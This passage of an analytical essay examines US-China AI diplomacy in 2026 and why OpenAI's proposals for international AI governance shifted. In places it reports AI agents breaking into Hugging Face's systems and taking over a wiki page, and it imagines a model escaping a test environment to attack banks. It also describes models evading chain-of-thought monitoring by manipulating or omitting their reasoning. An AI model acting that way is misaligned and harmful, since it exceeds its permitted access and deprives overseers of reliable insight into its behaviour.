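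Kazakhstan has joined both the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica. Countries aligned with neither the US nor China do not have to choose between them, and some would probably join a US-led safety body without leaving China's.

Chinese officials say the United Nations should have the central role. At the September 2025 meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for standards "based on broad consensus" and welcomed the UN's two new bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He also told countries to avoid "drawing ideological lines" and "erecting high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American technology controls. OpenAI has supported both practices by dividing AI into democratic and authoritarian kinds and by requesting export controls.

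All 193 UN members could attend the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating large models at another UN meeting in Geneva that week. Its proposal overlaps considerably with OpenAI's plan for common measurements.

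China risks little by supporting the UN, because an assembly of 193 states is unlikely to agree on intrusive inspections and China could veto any penalty in the Security Council. But Xi has asked for more than discussion. In Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

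No Chinese official appears to have replied in public to OpenAI's idea. The closest thing to a reply came on 19 May 2026, six days after Lehane's briefing, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the Beijing summit. He called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on AI's development and governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of China as a partner and did not suggest that it would join a US-led body.

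### What Trump and Xi agreed

While OpenAI was proposing a global body, the US and Chinese governments were building a smaller, bilateral arrangement. Guo announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI, the first element of that arrangement.

News of a meeting came two months later, in July, when the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first such dialogue under Trump. The two sides discussed AI in September, during consultations on economic and trade issues that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive".

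The Biden administration had treated AI talks with China as a job for diplomats and technology officials. An analysis from Fudan University published after the May summit noted, citing Reuters, that trade negotiators on both sides were now the main coordinators of the talks, and predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls. Lehane had wanted AI to rise above ordinary trade disputes, but the governments gave it to their trade negotiators, largely because those negotiators already met often.

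Xi's three-day visit to Washington in late September produced two results on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". China's State Council announced them the next day as an AI dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Reuters had reported before the visit that the channel would cover incidents serious enough to affect national security. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought it important that the countries now had working groups to stop problems from escalating.

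A hotline is useful even, and perhaps especially, between governments that distrust each other. If a model escaped from an American laboratory's test environment and started breaking into Chinese banks, the Chinese government could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack unless the US government warned it. But neither government committed to avoid building such a model.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to what Lehane suggested, because comparing tests is the main work of the AI institutes he wanted to link. The same report noted that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails in September because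 he feared losing America's lead.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control", and Trump named superintelligence among the subjects for more cooperation, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two men had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

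This would be a real step beyond the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence for it. Bessent gave two versions, one about "any military decisions" and one about "major" operations, and the second would exclude most of what drones do. The Chinese account that Xiong edited includes only Xi's general remark about human control.

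The competition continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

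OpenAI seems content with this smaller start. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about the US and China working together and saw communication as a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

### The case for including China

Software is easier to move across borders than plutonium. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can use them, including criminals who want to attack hospitals, and rules for American companies would not prevent this. Bessent said that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. He gave this as a reason for America to stay ahead, but an American lead does not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Common tests before release might at least catch the most dangerous models.

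China is also the only country besides the United States with a large share of the necessary computing power. Tanner and colleagues reported an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A pact between those two alone would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, while one that included every country except China would cover at most about 85%. These figures understate China's importance, because its best laboratories have stayed within months of the American ones with far less hardware.

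The argument is strongest when a body asks its members to slow down. If American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and pause alone for six months, they resume with a two-month lead, but if they pause for nine, they resume a month behind. Without China, the United States can't pause for longer than its lead without falling behind, and nobody knows in advance how long it will take to make a dangerous system safe. If China joined and both sides complied, the pause could last as long as the safety work required.

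China's absence matters much less for a weaker body. Ten institutes can agree on how to measure how well a model can hack without China's involvement, and if the test is good, Chinese developers will probably use it too, as they already do with many Western benchmarks. Chinese membership is therefore most valuable in a stronger body, which neither government has shown any wish to create.

### Objections to Chinese membership

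China might sign a rule and break it in secret, and Chinese negotiators will be just as concerned that the United States might do the same. How hard compliance is to verify depends on the rule. Anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing China's permission. An unreleased model in a closed data centre is harder to check. Tracking chips helps only when their makers cooperate, and China is building its own supply. Bessent thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in this, but American export records will miss any chips they make domestically.

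The United States and the Soviet Union solved a comparable problem by letting inspectors in. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Inspectors don't yet have an equally good way to check training runs, so it makes sense to begin with promises that outsiders can already check, such as publishing test results for released models.

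Sharing safety work can leak information that helps a rival. A warning that a model has found a flaw in widely used software reveals the flaw's existence to the recipient, and since 2021 China has required companies to report such flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. An intelligence service could exploit them before anyone repairs them. American agencies also collect software flaws, so China would have the same worry.

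This is a good reason to limit what members share, for example by sending out a warning only once a repair is ready, but not to share nothing. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install similar ones, which would make the United States safer. Sharing methods for stopping a model from escaping human control has a similar benefit, although, as Altman admitted in Delhi, better control also helps a dictator who wants an obedient system.

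Giving China a seat could undermine the body's legitimacy. Beijing could present itself as a responsible guardian of AI while its police use the technology for surveillance, and its delegates could try to weaken any standard that mentions human rights. These are serious problems if the body is to deal with all of AI's effects on society. A body that covered only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would give China less opportunity to whitewash its record and fewer reasons to obstruct. OpenAI is also badly placed to make this objection because it chose the UAE as its first national partner.

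China may refuse to join anything the United States runs. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raised this doubt on the day OpenAI published its September plan. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators already suspected Washington's motives for holding talks at all, and said Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The United States would plainly not join the Shanghai organisation and let China's government choose who runs it, and Beijing may see a US-led body the same way.

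Supporters of American leadership could rightly argue that someone has to start, that CAISI has good testers, and that the country with most of the computing power will have the most influence under any rules, but none of this requires the United States to hold a permanent chair. It could pay for much of the work, supply many of the experts and accept a director from Singapore or Switzerland, roughly as it did with the IAEA after 1961.

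The body would also have to offer China something. The Soviet Union got status and a secure seat, and China got loans from the World Bank. Altman's forum offered access to American technology in return for following the rules, but Washington was tightening the chip controls that keep that technology from China. China has shown only limited interest in the chips it may still buy. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can get with a licence. Equal treatment might appeal to Beijing more, and Washington would give up much less by offering it than by lifting its controls, but it is hard to reconcile with US leadership of the body.

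### A place for a Chinese institute

OpenAI's September plan did not settle whether China could be included. It listed institutes in ten countries as partners for CAISI, and China was not among them, though Lehane had said four months earlier that China could take part. The omission may only reflect which countries already work with CAISI, but OpenAI went beyond the existing network to include Germany and India.

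China has possible candidates. One is the academy that launched the evaluation initiative in Geneva. Another is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research institutions formed in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a looser group than CAISI or the British institute, and outsiders might reasonably question whether it speaks for the government. China has also accepted broad statements on AI safety. It and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, and it signed the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

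CAISI and a Chinese institute could start by running the same unclassified test on the same open-weight model and comparing results. If the results differed, both institutes would learn something about the test. Neither would have to reveal secrets or accept the other's authority. Bessent's planned exchange on testing would be a natural place to arrange this. The other institutes could join later, and who should lead would matter less once they were working together.

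## Why OpenAI's position changed: the competing explanations

OpenAI's position at five dates compares as follows.

| Date | Purpose | Leader | China's place | International powers | Requests at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reduce existential risk from superintelligence | The essay named nobody; Altman told senators the US should lead | Not named, but the plan covered any project above the threshold | Inspect, require audits, restrict deployment | Licences and safety tests for future models |
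| July 2024 | Keep democratic AI ahead of authoritarian AI | The US, at the head of a coalition | Outside the coalition, but a partner in dialogue | Unspecified; the IAEA and ICANN were possible models | Better security, more data centres, clear export rules |
| March 2025 | Make American AI prevail over Chinese AI | The US | Cut off from American AI | None | Voluntary tests and relief from state laws |
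| May 2026 | Make AI safer and more resilient | The US | Possible member | Global standards; no reported mention of inspection | Compulsory government tests of the most advanced models |
| September 2026 | Agree on measurements, human control and when to slow or stop | The US | Not among the partner institutes | None; governments decide what becomes law | Compulsory federal rules, with state laws until then |

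American leadership is the most constant element of OpenAI's position, and Altman called for it in the Senate as early as 2023. OpenAI has also always wanted to spare smaller developers from regulation. In 2023 it proposed exempting models below a high threshold, and in September 2026 Lehane wanted federal rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

After 2023, OpenAI proposed weaker international powers over AI, and it never returned to its earlier proposals. In the United States, it first asked for licences, then for voluntary tests, and later for compulsory tests. OpenAI at first did not name China, then excluded it, then presented it as a possible member. China was then missing from the list of partners. The four explanations below each account for only some of these changes.

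### One strategy in stages

The most charitable explanation is that OpenAI's position did not fundamentally change. On this account, OpenAI wanted democracies to get ahead in AI and then negotiate from strength, and by May 2026 it was time to negotiate. Altman's 2024 op-ed included both parts of this plan. In June 2026, he and Pachocki also claimed continuity, writing on behalf of OpenAI that "we have long believed" in an international organisation. In July, Lehane described the next steps as states passing similar laws, Congress turning them into a national standard, and the United States building a global framework on that standard.

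The claim that this belief was long-held is fair in Altman's case, since he brought up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, 2024 and 2026. But there is little sign of it in the March 2025 submission. The submission's export tiers gave the middle group of countries a way to move up a tier but cut off China and its allies. If OpenAI had expected to negotiate with China a year later, it might have mentioned that in the submission.

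The theory fits either a growing or a shrinking American lead. In the same submission, written for OpenAI, Lehane warned that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Fourteen months later he wanted to use it to create a global body, and by the end of July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios. A country has reason to negotiate before a shrinking lead disappears, but also when its lead is growing, because it can demand more. Nobody can test the theory on this point until OpenAI says how large a lead is enough.

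OpenAI's Global Affairs newsletter is better evidence, and it suggests that the company had not completely switched from seeking a lead to seeking negotiations. In an issue from the summer of 2026, after the Lehane briefing, OpenAI wanted a policy framework to help extend America's lead and called China "our biggest strategic competitor". It favored closer cooperation among AI safety institutes so that "democracies and like-minded nations" could share evaluations. It also hoped that American standards would become a model for other democracies. These proposals describe the 2024 coalition in more technical detail, with no obvious place for a Chinese institute.

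The theory of stages therefore describes fairly well what Altman has believed, but not what his company asked for in 2025. It also cannot explain why the international body lost its powers. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders also wanted to start with companies and individual countries, but their last stage was an authority that could inspect laboratories, whereas the last stage in the 2026 version is a set of standards.

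### New capabilities and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI said in September that it had changed its position because the technology had changed. Lehane cited the abilities of the company's new Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) was mainly worried about monitoring. OpenAI's primary method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this text in training, because grading it would give the model an incentive to hide its real aims. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without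 writing any reasoning down. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

Some evidence also came from inside OpenAI. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The pause is better evidence of a real change of mind than any essay, because a company that pauses training loses time against its rivals.

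But these events came too late to explain the May briefing. The Hugging Face incident happened that summer, and OpenAI began releasing Astra only days before Lehane's September essay. In May he could have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, which had already alarmed the White House, or to unpublished results at OpenAI. The explanation fits September much better, when he endorsed state bills that OpenAI had declined to support and called for agreed points at which development should slow or stop.

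This explanation fits 2024 and 2025 badly. Pachocki recalled that in mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow first showed that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, he and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. If such evidence determined the company's policy, its requests should have become stricter over the next two years. Instead, OpenAI asked for voluntary tests, and Altman told Senator Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. A defender could reply that people often take a danger seriously only after something goes wrong, and a promising research result is not an incident. That is believable, but it means that the company's leaders waited for harm before acting, which they had warned governments against in 2023.

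Greater danger should also have led OpenAI to propose a stronger international body. Pachocki wanted "widely mandated safety bars" and thought outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Fifteen days later, the company published its standards plan, which did not assign enforcement to any international body. OpenAI's scientists and its policy staff may have disagreed about what was achievable.

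Kahn also pointed out that Pachocki wanted laboratories to slow down, yet his best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them for defence against other AI systems. A laboratory could build defensive systems while holding back other work, but the same research often serves both. Kahn also reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI could still have become sincerely more worried about AI while being slow to publicise its own accidents.

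### A different message for each audience

A simpler possibility is that OpenAI tells each audience what it wants to hear. If so, its message should change when the government changes, and it should tell different audiences different things at about the same time.

The best example is from March 2025, when Lehane's submission began with a quotation from Trump's executive order about "America's global dominance", followed by a line from Vice President Vance. Two days before he sent it, he told Fox Business, in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, that the administration had been "incredibly accessible". On the day he sent it, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described how leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. Fortune (2025) drew the same contrast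 for Altman, whose company now wanted protection from state bills.

Trump's return cannot have started the change, however, because Altman published his op-ed on democratic AI in July 2024, six months before the inauguration. He told Axios at the time that OpenAI would "proudly work with" whoever won the election. The op-ed would have suited either party, since Joe Biden had made the contest between democracies and autocracies a theme of his foreign policy and Republicans wanted to beat China. Altman could therefore have written it out of conviction or to win political support.

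OpenAI's requests in 2026 are difficult to explain as flattery, because they often went further than the administration wanted. Lehane suggested a global body after the White House had repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, and three weeks later the company asked Congress for compulsory tests that Trump's order avoided. That summer Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman had also talked to the White House about building tools to "pace" AI development, which he wanted the government to control. But the administration had moved in the same direction as OpenAI. By May it was considering its own talks with Beijing and had become more worried about cyberattacks.

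Audience does explain when OpenAI mentions China as a partner. Lehane made the offer to reporters who had asked about the Beijing summit. He didn't repeat it in his July and September essays, and the June blueprint for Congress left China out. The newsletter, which deals largely with Washington policy, described China as a strategic competitor. Every lobbyist chooses what to emphasise, and that isn't dishonest. But Chinese membership would be the hardest part of the plan to get through Washington, and OpenAI has hardly begun to argue for it there.

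### Distant rules in place of nearer ones

The least flattering explanation is that an international agency which may exist in ten years costs a company nothing today, while a state law can cost it money next January. Talking about the agency also makes the company look responsible and may persuade legislators to wait for a better solution at a higher level.

The record up to 2025 fits this explanation well. OpenAI lobbied for lighter European rules in 2022, and its leaders called for a world authority in 2023. In July 2024 Altman proposed new global institutions, and the next month OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in California. In August 2025 Lehane asked Governor Newsom to accept a company's signature on the EU's code of practice as compliance with California's rules. According to an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, cited in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial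 Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026), OpenAI was one of five technology companies that had shaped and weakened that code, including by softening its duties on copyright and discrimination. Those duties are not the most important ones for catastrophic risk, but the request to California is still the clearest case of OpenAI offering a foreign rule as a substitute for a local one.

OpenAI's support for binding American rules in 2026 counts against this explanation, and strongly against the part about delay. If the company had wanted to use international talks to postpone domestic law, it would have told Congress to wait for an agreement with China. Lehane argued the reverse in September, writing that the United States must establish credible standards at home before it can lead abroad, and that "Congress should act before it adjourns." He wanted states to keep passing laws in the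 meantime.

A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible: OpenAI accepts duties to test, report and disclose but resists giving anyone else the power to stop it. The June blueprint fits this version because it denied federal testers a veto and offered companies relief from state laws in return. The September standards also fit. Lehane's call for shared criteria on when development should stop is the hardest evidence to reconcile with it, though he did not say who would enforce them. If OpenAI supported a bill that let CAISI block a release, this version would also be wrong.

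### What the critics said in April 2026

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's motives followed its April paper on industrial policy. In Fortune, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that its ideas would require enormous political effort, which nobody at OpenAI seemed to be making. He suggested that the industry redirect its lobbyists and campaign money to the policies it said it wanted. Whether a company does this is a good test of its sincerity, and a harder one to pass than publishing the right proposals.

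Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, but thought the document deserved serious attention because governments were behind. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 and had handwritten notes of them. She complained about the gap between naming a solution and building a way to achieve it.

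Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the paper was an improvement and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports. But he objected to the campaign against Alex Bores, and he accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, including Encode, during the debate on SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, had answered in October 2025 that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that the company had legitimate questions about who was funding the group.

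Salvaggio compared the April paper with SB 1047, which OpenAI had helped to defeat. Both included outside audits, incident reports and wider public access to AI, which the bill would have provided through a public computing cluster. He allowed that, on a sympathetic reading, OpenAI had objected to a state making these rules or to the details of the bill. OpenAI now encourages states to pass frontier safety laws, so it cannot have objected in principle to states making them. The details are a likelier reason, since the laws OpenAI now praises mostly lack SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its threat of lawsuits by the state.

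Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, went further and suspected a "regulatory moat", meaning rules so expensive to follow that only the largest companies can comply. Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to those companies and should not entrench them. He also argued that public rules would reduce the power of laboratories that now largely regulate themselves. Altman had made a similar point to the G7 leaders in June, telling them that "no single lab should be making the decisions", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

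Lehane's argument is more convincing than Nemitz's as long as the threshold stays high, because any developer that can afford to train a frontier model can afford an auditor. Nemitz's worry would be stronger if the threshold didn't keep up with AI progress and began to cover ordinary developers. It would also be stronger under Altman's forum, which would control access to models. A developer that publishes its weights can't take them back from a country that breaks the rules, so the forum might unintentionally favor closed companies such as OpenAI.

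Part of Nemitz's case is that Microsoft lobbied to keep the environmental records of data centres secret, which is weak evidence about OpenAI. But he also set OpenAI a fair test when he said it should begin by "reversing its opposition to binding AI safety legislation". Five weeks later OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory evaluations and annual audits, so it met that test at least in part. Fortune's story included no detailed reply from OpenAI to the April critics, only a quotation from the company's introductory post, which called the ideas "a starting point for discussion".

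### What is peculiar to OpenAI

OpenAI's rivals have also compared AI to nuclear technology and argued that democracies should take the lead before sharing the benefits. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October Hassabis suggested starting with a body like the UN's climate panel and perhaps one day having an equivalent of the IAEA. A year later, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI by controlling the supply of chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Altman had made a similar proposal in an op-ed three months earlier.

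Competition with China was also a common theme in March 2025. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to the White House, and found that the companies had strong views but did not agree on regulation or on how best to thwart China.

In 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of slowing down slightly before OpenAI did. On 4 June it argued that the world should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to help build the systems a credible pause would need, including ways to verify one. On 8 June Altman and Pachocki published their own call for an organisation that could help the world slow down.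 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* presented their call as following Anthropic's.

By mid-July all three companies' leaders had published plans for outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matched each plan with an existing regulator:

- Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day.
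- Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, the organisation that American brokers fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. It would start with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory.
- Altman's forum was closest to the IAEA, with access to models and markets as its leverage.

Three rivals reached similar conclusions within five weeks, which is some evidence for the second explanation, since all of them could see what the newest models could do. But they also shared a new problem, because Washington had twice intervened that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, without settled rules. A company facing such interventions may prefer a predictable law to no law, and OpenAI did ask in its newsletter for a clear process in place of "an unpredictable bottleneck". This motive cannot have produced OpenAI's blueprint, which is dated 2 June, before those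 interventions, but it may well have made the company more eager for a law by September.

The laboratories differed most on China. At the G7 lunch in June, Amodei called for a trade framework for chips and critical components that would exclude China, according to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. He and Hassabis both asked for a US-led coalition, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Altman instead spoke of an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. When Hassabis published his plan the next month, he hoped the American effort would lead to shared international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that it was unclear why China would heed an American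 body.

OpenAI's proposals are open to the same objection, but Lehane had at least suggested giving China a seat. This offer was unusual among the leading American laboratories and had little obvious commercial value to OpenAI, which does not sell its models in China. OpenAI's record on domestic regulation is less flattering. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Altman had recommended a similar licensing power to the Senate in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI asked Congress not to grant it.
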